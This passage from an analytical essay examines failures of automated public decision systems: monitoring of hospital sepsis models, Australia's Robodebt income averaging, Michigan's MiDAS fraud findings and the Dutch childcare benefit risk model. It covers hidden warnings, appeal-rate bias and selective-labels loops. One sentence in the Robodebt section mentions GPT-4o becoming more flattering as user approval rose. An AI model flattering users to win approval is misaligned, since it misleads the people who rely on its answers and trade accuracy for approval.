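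The last column is the most worrying because almost every hospital that did not report monitoring its models after launch said it did not know whether it monitored them. Only about 3% said they did no monitoring. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors the models, staff on the wards are unlikely to know whom to tell about a bad model.

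In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating the models, and a quarter of hospitals had four such groups. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. Several groups can catch one another's mistakes if each has a defined task, but otherwise each may assume that another is doing the work. The survey does not show whether the groups had defined tasks. It also does not record how hospitals measured accuracy, so a hospital that tested the original sepsis model over whole stays could truthfully have said that it had evaluated the model's accuracy.

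Small hospitals have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's performance precisely each month, and better organisation cannot change that. In the Mass General Brigham trial, two critical access hospitals, a category for remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds, had a total of 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, about nine per hospital per month. If a model's true AUC is 0.75, a monthly estimate based on nine cases could easily fall anywhere between 0.56 and 0.94. That range includes both Epic's original claims and the Michigan result. Pooling a month of data from ten such hospitals could narrow the range to about 0.69 to 0.81, but the pooled figure could look normal even if the model were failing at one of them.

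## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt, the scheme through which the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019, used a simple rule, not a learned model. Its software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Anyone with the right payslips could check one of these debts by hand, whereas checking the sepsis model took thousands of patient records and some statistics. The technology therefore explains very little of why the scheme lasted more than four years, which makes the organisation's role easier to see.

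Michigan's unemployment-benefit software made much the same mistake between 2013 and 2015. The state later re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the results show that the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors.

### The averaging error

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and held recipients' fortnightly declarations, while the tax office held the totals that employers reported for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out how the department combined the two:

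1. The software picked out people whose employers had reported more income than they had declared.
2. The department asked those people to explain the difference.
3. If they did not disprove it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights.
4. Wherever this average exceeded the declared income, the department assumed that the person had under-reported and demanded part of the benefit back.

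Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The yearly total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore wrongly shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule, the person might receive A$500 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100. The imaginary A$1,000 would then cut each payment by A$450, creating a debt of A$5,850 over 13 payments. The department could add a 10% penalty. The average is A$1,000 too low in each working fortnight, but that does not reduce the debt, because the person was not receiving a benefit then.

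A second person might really have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming benefits for half the year. The tax office would hold the same total for both people, and the department would hold the same declarations. No analysis of those two records could tell the honest person from the dishonest one, so a false debt was not diagnosable from them, though payslips would reveal it.

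Compliance officers used to look for such evidence by examining each file and using their legal powers to question employers, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income. Officers reviewed roughly 20,000 discrepancies a year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes for pay received five years earlier. If they did not respond, the department treated this as grounds for a debt.

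In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, so the figure does not show how many people owed nothing, but it is hard to read as support for the method. In mid-2015, the department tested its procedure on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond. The royal commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

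### Where the warnings stopped

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed who had known what. A summary of its report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, traces each warning through the government.

The earliest warning came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation behind the payments. In November 2014, they advised that a debt based on income averaging might not be consistent with that legislation. A separate department, Human Services, ran the payments, and the Law Society Journal notes that the royal commission found no evidence that the advice went to Human Services at the time.

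Social Services sent written objections in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". The next draft of the proposal no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation. In March, a Cabinet committee approved a version stating that "there would be no change to how income is assessed". Officials at Social Services could have taken this to mean that Human Services had given up averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not ask whether it had. The royal commission thought that Wilson avoided inquiring too closely because Human Services resisted advice and the minister wanted the proposal to go ahead.

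Staff at Human Services drafted a brief on the trial's results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but an e-mail of November 2015 records Withnell's decision not to send it. The royal commission considered two explanations. Campbell may have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or staff may have been afraid to deliver bad news.

Front-line employees also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told a supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that the new process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt. Taylor then went to more senior managers, and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns. That month another employee told a journalist that the department was issuing incorrect debts, and that staff were not allowed to check the automated results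 against evidence people had already provided. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing about this, but it did not address the incorrect debts.

Senior managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A false debt added to both, so these measures improved as false debts increased, just as user approval rose when GPT-4o became more flattering. Public debate about the scheme's accuracy made a similar mistake. Human Services reported that about 80% of its letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. That understated the errors, because people who never replied could be given a debt by default and were then counted in the 80%.

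The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions about individuals, set aside several averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it concluded that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made these cases public, but the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the key 2017 decision. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court concluded that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or taking the question to a court.

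The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, came closest to stopping the scheme. The Ombudsman's inquiry opened in January 2017 and covered whether the scheme complied with the law. Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 legal advice at the first meeting. They then obtained new advice from one of its authors, who now accepted averaging as a "last resort". The royal commission considered the new advice wrong and given under pressure. In February, Social Services sent the Ombudsman only the new advice. But Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman a 2015 document that referred to legislative change, and the Ombudsman's staff asked again. On 1 March, Social Services supplied both pieces of advice and falsely said that Human Services had changed its proposal in response to the earlier concerns.

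The Ombudsman therefore had the decisive document and still reported in April that the scheme was consistent with the law. Only those under investigation had explained the document. Both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. When the Ombudsman questioned the scheme's legality in a new draft report in early 2019, Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the passage. Two weeks later, government solicitors advised that a woman challenging her debt in court had good prospects of success.

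Work by outside experts also went unfinished. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers almost finished a critical report in 2017, but the royal commission found that Campbell decided the department should not receive it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful. Social Services paid the invoice but did not have the draft finalised or show it to the minister.

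Ms Masterton sued in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated her debt five days later. Another recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The government tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging in either case, but the litigation led it to consult the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. In September, the Solicitor-General concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The minister received that opinion five weeks later. On 19 November 2019, the government announced the end of debts based solely on averaging, five years after its own lawyers had first objected.

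### Repayments, compensation and findings

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. These figures show the scale of the debts that lacked a lawful basis, but not how many people owed nothing. The government cancelled debts that rested even partly on averaging, and some of those recipients had probably been overpaid.

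Compensation came separately. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that members of a class action shared about A$112 million in 2022. SBS notes that this settlement, agreed in 2021, could not take account of what the royal commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Some of the harm cannot be repaired with money. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

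The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

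The NACC found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services when officials designed the scheme and later became prime minister. The royal commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026) replied in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the new investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The inquiries' differing findings leave some doubt about how far the dishonesty extended, but both found that officials had deliberately misled others.

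### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties, in many cases without any human decision. Government Technology reports that the penalties were four times the disputed amount and the highest in the country, and that the agency seized wages and tax refunds to collect them.

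A first, partial review attracted the most attention. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) gives the basis of that figure, which was 22,427 reviewed cases out of about 53,600. The agency then examined the rest, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for every fraud penalty that nobody had appealed:

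| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the first review covered only findings made by the computer alone, about 75% of the remaining 17,800 or so were reversed. The 93% therefore overstates the error rate for the whole group, which was still 85%. WKAR (2017) reports that the state was refunding US$20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

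The agency explained that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. A finding of fraud involves a judgement about intention, which wage records cannot settle because someone who misunderstands a form can leave the same data as someone who lies on it.

In other cases the arithmetic was wrong in the same way as in Australia. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. Someone who earned US$7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned US$600 a week for all 13 weeks, including seven on unemployment benefit. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among the cases that investigators had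 handled to such averaging. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In its review, the agency reversed fraud findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often did not. A reversal therefore often meant that the agency could not prove its accusation, and some of the people it cleared may have under-reported their wages.

Investigators' findings were reversed about half as often as the computer's, but the agency sent investigators only some of the cases, and those may have been easier to get right. The difference therefore does not show that investigators prevented half of the errors. Investigators also did not reliably catch the averaging error. An employee who approves a calculation without obtaining new evidence is unlikely to discover that the existing evidence was inadequate. Australia tried a similar remedy in 2017, when Tudge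 required a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging, but the department continued averaging for more than two years.

### Why successful appeals understate error

An agency that judges its accuracy by the appeals it loses may underestimate its mistakes, because many people who receive wrong notices may not appeal. Suppose it sends 10,000 notices, of which 6,000 are wrong. If people appeal 5% of the wrong notices and 80% of those 300 appeals succeed, the agency sees 240 reversals. That is 2.4% of its notices, while the true error rate is 60%.

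In general, if w is the share of notices that are wrong, a the share of wrong notices that people appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed, then

reversals as a share of all notices = w × a × s.

An agency could halve this figure by halving a, for example with a more complicated form or a shorter deadline. Its record would then look twice as good even though its notices had not improved.

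The success rate among appeals is not a reliable measure either. If people also appeal 1% of the 4,000 correct notices and lose every time, the agency loses 240 of 340 appeals, or 71%, which is higher than the true error rate. If they appeal 10% instead, the agency loses only 34%. The result depends on who decides to appeal, which the agency does not know.

In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions they heard in the year to September 2016. At that rate, appeals would have changed about 2,000 fraud findings, or 3% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, only 7% of findings would have changed. By contrast, the review of unappealed cases reversed 65% of the total.

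People have many reasons not to appeal a wrong notice. In Australia, they might have moved house and never received the letter, or no longer have their payslips. The royal commission also described the stigma of receiving benefits, which ministers increased by failing to distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. Someone who feels accused of a crime may pay to end the accusation.

A small random audit avoids this bias because recipients do not choose which cases it examines. If an agency obtained payslips for 100 randomly selected notices and found 60 were wrong, it could estimate that the error rate was between about 50% and 70%. The agency would have to seek the evidence itself for people who did not reply, because leaving them out would bring back the bias.

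The reasons judges give in appeals are more useful than the number of reversals. Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, so the tribunal's conclusion that income averaging did not prove one person's debt applied equally to hundreds of thousands of others. Reading that one decision carefully could have been enough to show that the system had failed. One decision would not be enough for a learned model, because a wrong answer in one case may have little to do with how the model reached its answer in the next.

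### Structural secrecy and deliberate concealment

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way organisations keep knowledge from their own members without anyone planning it. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite years of evidence of damage to the seals that failed. Division of work separates people who each understand one part of a problem. Senior managers have time only for summaries, so detail is lost and doubts tend to drop out as reports move up the hierarchy. Outside regulators depend on the organisation for much of their information.

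Much of Robodebt fits this description. Social Services understood the law, while Human Services understood the calculation. Tribunal decisions went to an appeals branch that treated them as individual disputes. Ministers received counts of completed reviews. The tax office supplied the income data, but one of its officials told the royal commission that it took no specific steps to make sure every use of the data was lawful. All of this could happen without anyone lying. The two officials most involved in devising the scheme believed in 2014 that averaging had "always been used", and the royal commission found no evidence that they knew at the time it was unlawful.

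The rest involved decisions to keep information from the next reader, which structural secrecy cannot explain. The word "averaging" was removed from a proposal because lawyers had objected to it, and the Ombudsman was given a false account of why the objection no longer applied.

The timing also counts against structural secrecy as the main explanation. If the scheme had continued because knowledge of the problem was scattered, it should have ended soon after somebody assembled that knowledge. By January 2017 staff, welfare organisations and the press had described the problem in public. An acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice about it that month. The royal commission found that Campbell stopped work on a reply because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. In July a barrister criticised the scheme at a legal conference, and the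 department's chief lawyer e-mailed Campbell a summary the same evening. Averaging continued for another 28 months. The scheme ran for about 18 months before the public criticism of early 2017 and for almost three years after it.

However, the concealment in 2017 created structural secrecy for people who arrived later. Michael Keenan, who became the responsible minister that December, read a briefing that described the legal basis as "sound" and cited the Ombudsman's report. He could have asked more questions, and the royal commission criticised him for not doing so, but he saw an independent body's apparent approval and no sign of how the departments had obtained it.

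Robodebt is strong evidence for the thesis that failures last because organisations keep the evidence from people able to act on it. It also resembles Crozier's vicious circle, in which managers respond to trouble by tightening control. In 2018, while the complaints were unresolved, the government extended interest charges on the debts and approved orders to stop debtors from leaving the country. But some of the people who had the evidence were able to act on it and chose not to, so the thesis needs to be amended.

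### The defence of bureaucratic procedure

Some of bureaucracy's own defining features exposed the errors. The German sociologist Max Weber, in the classic account of bureaucracy, included written files, fixed areas of responsibility and a regular right of appeal among them. In Australia, the tribunal had to give reasons for its decisions, and the courts could require the government to defend a debt. The e-mail marked "DO NOT FORWARD" survived in the files, where investigators found it eight years later. In Michigan, while officials refused to explain what had gone wrong, judges' written decisions and internal records released under freedom-of-information law pointed to faults in the data.

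Robodebt also did away with procedure. Under the old system, an officer with a defined duty had to examine the file and establish that a debt existed before the department demanded payment. Automation removed most of that work, and much of the expected saving came from removing it. Michigan likewise let its software make fraud findings alone until August 2015. Its 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit codified the practices it had since adopted (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). On this view, both agencies had too little bureaucracy at the point where they decided that someone owed a debt or had committed fraud.

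The defence is persuasive about how the truth came out but less so about how long it took. The files were more useful for reconstructing the scheme in 2023 than for stopping it in 2015. Officials also used procedure to excuse inaction. They did not have to send the minister a legal opinion that was still a draft, or change anything because of a tribunal decision that nobody appealed. A lawsuit had more effect because the government had to respond to it.

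Most of the royal commission's recommendations call for more or better procedure. They include a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, publication of important first-tier decisions, and a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted all of the recommendations fully or in principle. One recommendation would give Social Services three months to either finalise a draft legal opinion or record why it didn't need to. That rule would have required a decision on the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before averaging ended. Officials could still have decided to do nothing, provided someone signed the reasons.

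The recommendation on staff reports is weaker because it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who must answer. It calls for "better feedback processes" and for managers to review and respond to what staff tell them. Colleen Taylor had already tried reporting to a supervisor, a help desk, two levels of management and the head of the department.

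## A fraud-risk model in the Dutch tax administration

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a learned model to select claims for childcare and housing benefit for its staff to check by hand. An official made every decision, whereas the software in Australia and Michigan produced debts and fraud findings. But the model selected childcare claimants without Dutch nationality about six times as often as other claimants, relative to their numbers, and the administration did not properly examine that pattern until late 2019.

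The model was part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded sums that many could not repay. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A second inquiry, into the wider fight against welfare fraud, published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in 2024. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* cites that report for documented cases that illustrate the risk of discrimination in profiling.

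### How the model chose claims

The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in a letter of 26 November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Once a month, before paying benefits, the administration ran its draft decisions through the model, which gave each a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

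The score combined a few dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, these included income, existing benefit debts, the distance between home and nursery, and whether the claimant had a partner or Dutch nationality. Officials included nationality partly because a gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to collect benefits in their names, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' claims.

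The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained some of the model's scorecards for its 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In May 2018, one value of the nationality indicator added eight points to a claim's score, as did a missing or unknown nationality, while the other value subtracted one point. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but no indicator measured that.

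The model learned from claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. A second letter, from December 2021, adds that for the first training, officials took examples of "risk signals" from the predecessor of the administration's fraud register (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). They later added the results of checks that the model itself had prompted and some claims picked at random.

A high score could delay a new claimant's first payment by a month or more. Existing claimants kept their current benefit but had to wait for any increase. The caseworker usually asked the parent for documents. If the parent did not send them, or the administration did not record them properly, the administration could wrongly cut the benefit. Caseworkers did not know the score or the reason for the check, but they could see the claimant's nationality in the file.

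### The model, the law and the fraud lists

Families were ruined mostly by what the administration did after a check. Until October 2019, it applied the law so strictly that a small fault could cost a parent the whole benefit. For example, if a parent received €10,000 towards childcare but had paid only €900 of a €1,000 personal contribution, the administration could demand the full €10,000 back. A perfectly accurate model would not have prevented this, and might have led to more such demands by finding more small faults.

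Other parents came under suspicion by routes that did not start with the model:

| Practice | Effect on parents | Connection with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of suspected organised fraud | Checks on parents who used a particular childcare provider | Staff used risk scores in some cases |
| Fraud register (FSV) | A record of suspicion that often started an inquiry | Its predecessor supplied early training cases |
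| Supervision list | A manual check of every claim or change, for a long time | Results of the checks became training cases |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | Refusal of an affordable repayment plan | A high score did not automatically lead to it |

Accounts often conflate the model with the administration's other uses of nationality data. Thompson (2024) wrote in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* that the government had manipulated an algorithm to flag people with dual nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model did not use dual nationality, so it scored someone with Dutch and Moroccan passports the same as someone with only a Dutch one. The administration did unlawfully keep data on dual nationality, and staff requested it when investigating organised fraud.

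Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) made the model widely known outside the Netherlands. Its FAQ on the report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The numbers support this, since the model prompted about 26,000 checks of childcare claims from 2014 to 2019, or some 4,300 a year, in a country where about 583,000 households received the benefit.

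Still, the model and the other practices were less separate than the government first said. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the investigations of organised fraud had not used the model. After journalists' questions led to a new search, it corrected the statement in April 2022 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers later found three preliminary inquiries in which the scores had helped trigger an investigation. It could not reconstruct every time staff had shared scores, because nobody had kept a record.

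### Why the model seemed to confirm itself

The model did well by the measure an enforcement agency would naturally watch. Ministerie van Financiën (2023) reported that staff acting on its advice made over 90,000 checks across both benefits between 2014 and 2019. They lowered the award in more than two-thirds of these checks and raised it in nearly 6,000.

A claim could be reduced because it was wrong or because papers were missing. The ministry planned to review a sample of files to find out what explained the results. Even if every reduction had been right, the figure would give no information about the claims that nobody checked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An agency learns the right answer only for the cases it selects, so it has no record of errors among the rest.

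Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 claims, and 2% of the claims in each group are irregular. Inspectors check a random 10% of group A's claims and a random 1% of group B's, and recognise every irregular claim they check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 200 | 200 |
| Claims inspected | 1,000 | 100 |
| Irregular claims found | 20 | 2 |
| Irregular claims missed | 180 | 198 |
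| Correct claims inspected | 980 | 98 |
| Share of inspections that find something | 2% | 2% |

Group A supplies 20 of the 22 recorded cases, so a simple count makes it look ten times as dishonest as group B. If the agency divides next year's 1,100 inspections in proportion to this year's findings, group A again gets 1,000 and group B gets 100. The expected findings are again 20 and 2, and the pattern can continue indefinitely without anyone intending it.

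Dividing findings by inspections removes the illusion in this example because the inspectors chose at random within each group. A model doesn't choose at random, so it might select only the most suspicious-looking claims in group B but a much wider range in group A, which would make the two rates incomparable. Training data can also recreate the illusion. If the incorrect examples come from a fraud register that contains 20 people from group A for every two from group B, while the correct examples contain equal numbers of both, a model will learn that belonging to group A is a strong sign of fraud.

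Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the Dutch system a "discriminatory loop". The record suggests that such a loop existed, but that the results of checks could also correct the model. According to the ministry, the nationality indicator lost weight over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims from people who were not Dutch. In October 2018 officials removed it from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. Each needless check had provided evidence against the false association, but the correction took five years, and the burden fell on the people the model selected. The model received much less evidence about errors among people it rarely selected. Claims picked at random could have provided that evidence, but it is unclear how many there were.

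### What can reveal a failure in one group

In 2022 the ministry published a comparison of the people whose claims the model had selected with everyone receiving the benefit, in Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*:

| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected claims | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Claimant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
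| Median time since activation of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |

Officials had included the indicator in the last row to estimate how long a person had lived in the country. The ministry did not acknowledge to parliament until 2022 that the indicator was linked to nationality. Indicators of this kind may explain why removing nationality from the model changed so little. In one month of 2019, after the removal, 21% of the thousand highest-scoring childcare claims still came from people who were not Dutch, compared with 4.5% of the other claims.

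These figures prove unequal scrutiny, but not that the model misjudged anyone. The ministry pointed out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. If foreign claimants made six times as many errors, an accurate model would also have selected them more often. (The data protection authority considered the use of nationality discriminatory in any case, because a less intrusive method was available and the distinction was out of proportion to its purpose.)

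An overall success rate cannot answer the question, because the rate may be much lower for one group. Suppose that 210 of 1,000 selected claims come from people without Dutch nationality, as in the table, and that staff reduce 40% of those claims and 73% of the others. The overall rate would be 66%, about what the administration achieved, but most checks on people without Dutch nationality would have delayed payments to people who had made no mistake. The ministry's analysis gives no reduction rates by nationality, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

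The most direct remedy is to inspect a random sample of all claims, because this shows how common errors are among people the model would never select. It also provides a baseline for the model's success rate. The main drawback is that fewer errors are corrected. The administration made about 15,000 checks a year. If it had used 5% of them, about 770, on random claims, and 2% of those claims had been irregular, those checks would have found 15 errors instead of about 510.

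Even if that sample had come entirely from childcare benefit, it would have contained only about 31 claimants without Dutch nationality. To compare groups, an agency has to sample each one separately. By the formula used earlier for Claude's answers, the agency would need about 520 claims per group to distinguish error rates of 2% and 0.2%, but about 3,800 to distinguish 2% from 3%. Almost everyone in such a sample would be honest, so the agency should keep paying them while it checks their claims.

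Comparing error rates by group needs little extra inspection once a random sample exists, but the agency must know who belongs to which group. The tax administration knew who was Dutch, but since 2014 the population register has not shown whether Dutch citizens have another nationality, and the data protection authority ruled that keeping the older records was unlawful. The administration therefore cannot use nationality records to tell whether it checks Dutch citizens with foreign parents more often than others. The rule that keeps officials from misusing this information also keeps them from discovering some kinds of discrimination.

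Outsiders with access to other data can fill part of the gap. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This ratio is lower than the sixfold one for nationality, but it covers a much broader group and every kind of supervision. A statistics office could make such comparisons regularly and give the agency only group totals. Asking people to volunteer their background would be less intrusive, but those with the most reason to distrust the government may be the least willing to answer.

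Telling caseworkers why the model selected a claim costs the least money. If a caseworker learns that a housing benefit claim was selected partly because the rent was divisible by ten, an indicator the model actually used, they can check the lease and move on. A caseworker who sees the same poor reason fifty times can report it. Dutch caseworkers could not have noticed such a pattern because their files came with no explanation.

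There is a case for hiding the reason a claim was selected, because people told to expect an error are more likely to find one. Reviewers of sepsis cases likewise should not see the model's alerts. An agency could have caseworkers record a first judgement before the software displays the reason, though this would slow the check. The explanation also has to be simple enough to use, which is difficult when dozens of indicators interact. In a 2021 pilot on 500 housing benefit claims, the administration tried a replacement in which any one of several indicators, such as three rent changes in quick succession, could select a claim. Staff knew the reason and told the claimant. They also started without the old training cases.

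### Who noticed, and why the model stopped

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, the year the model started. After hearing the administration's explanation, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The administration could have tested this within months by comparing the selected claims with all claims. It had the data, so its blindness was incidental in Bajaj's terms. But it evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield instead. It first examined the output as a whole in late 2019, when a government advisory committee asked who had the highest scores.

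By then outsiders had been complaining for years. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the administration kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, Nextens reports. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm when half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign descent. The data protection authority received one tip in April 2017 and another in July. The tax administration replied that month that it had no data on Dutch claimants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority published its findings in July 2020, more than three years after the first tip, and later fined the administration €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

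The complaints showed that something had failed, but not which part of the system. The agency and the nursery had good evidence that the administration was treating foreign parents differently, but the spreadsheet was part of the fraud investigations, not the model. No parent could have discovered the model's bias from a single letter. Successful appeals, which were also a poor measure of error in Michigan, would not have shown who escaped checks altogether. The false denial of 2017 supports the thesis that organisations keep evidence from people who could act on it, but much of the evidence about the model did not exist until somebody made the comparison.

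The administration stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff the model depended on to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It made the decision permanent in July 2020, saying that the model did not meet data protection law. Amnesty's report appeared more than a year after that.

This sequence looks less odd when compared with research on other withdrawn systems. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They identified six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover a harm, gather evidence about its cause, publicise it and argue with the owner, who then decides what to do and may shut the system down. The time from discovery to abandonment ranged from hours to years. In Arkansas, a disabled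 resident asked the state to turn off an algorithm that had cut home-care hours, and the state did so only after three years, a campaign and a court ruling.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the differences partly to whether the public knows about a system and can examine it, how visible the criticism is, and what regulators can demand. Parents did not know that the Dutch model had scored them, whereas a chatbot's critics can reproduce a bad answer in minutes. The data protection authority could demand the scorecards, though the administration had not documented any training before March 2016. The study relies on public records and selected, well-documented cases, so its 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. It also cannot rule out private reasons for a withdrawal; without the ministry's letter, the Dutch case might have looked like a decision on principle.

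### Changes in the Netherlands by 2026

The Netherlands has produced more guidance on profiling since the scandal, but few binding limits. In February 2025 the human rights institute published a framework for assessing whether risk profiling discriminates (Human Rights Board, *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling*, 2025). Three organisations have piloted a separate five-step discrimination test that public bodies can use to examine their own services, according to the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK, 2026). The test remains voluntary (DutchNews, *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push*, 2026). There is also a public register of government algorithms, but agencies contribute to it voluntarily and it is incomplete.

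The sharpest criticism came in May 2026 from the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, which the government had set up partly because of the scandal. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) recommends that the government stop its current data-driven profiling and inspect either random cases or all of them. The commission adds that if the government continues to profile people, it should first show that the method does not discriminate. The commission's examples include the student finance agency DUO, which apologised in 2024 because its checks on grants for students living away from home had indirectly discriminated against those with a migration background.

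The commission also found that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired its work on profiling, made a stronger claim in UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), saying that research shows random sampling is at least as effective. That is doubtful as a general rule. If errors are rare and a model finds them in even a third of the cases it selects, random checks will find far fewer for the same effort. Random checks may still serve the public better if most of the errors the model finds are only missing documents, or if its mistakes cost as much to repair as they did in this scandal. An agency that has never inspected a random sample cannot know which of these applies.

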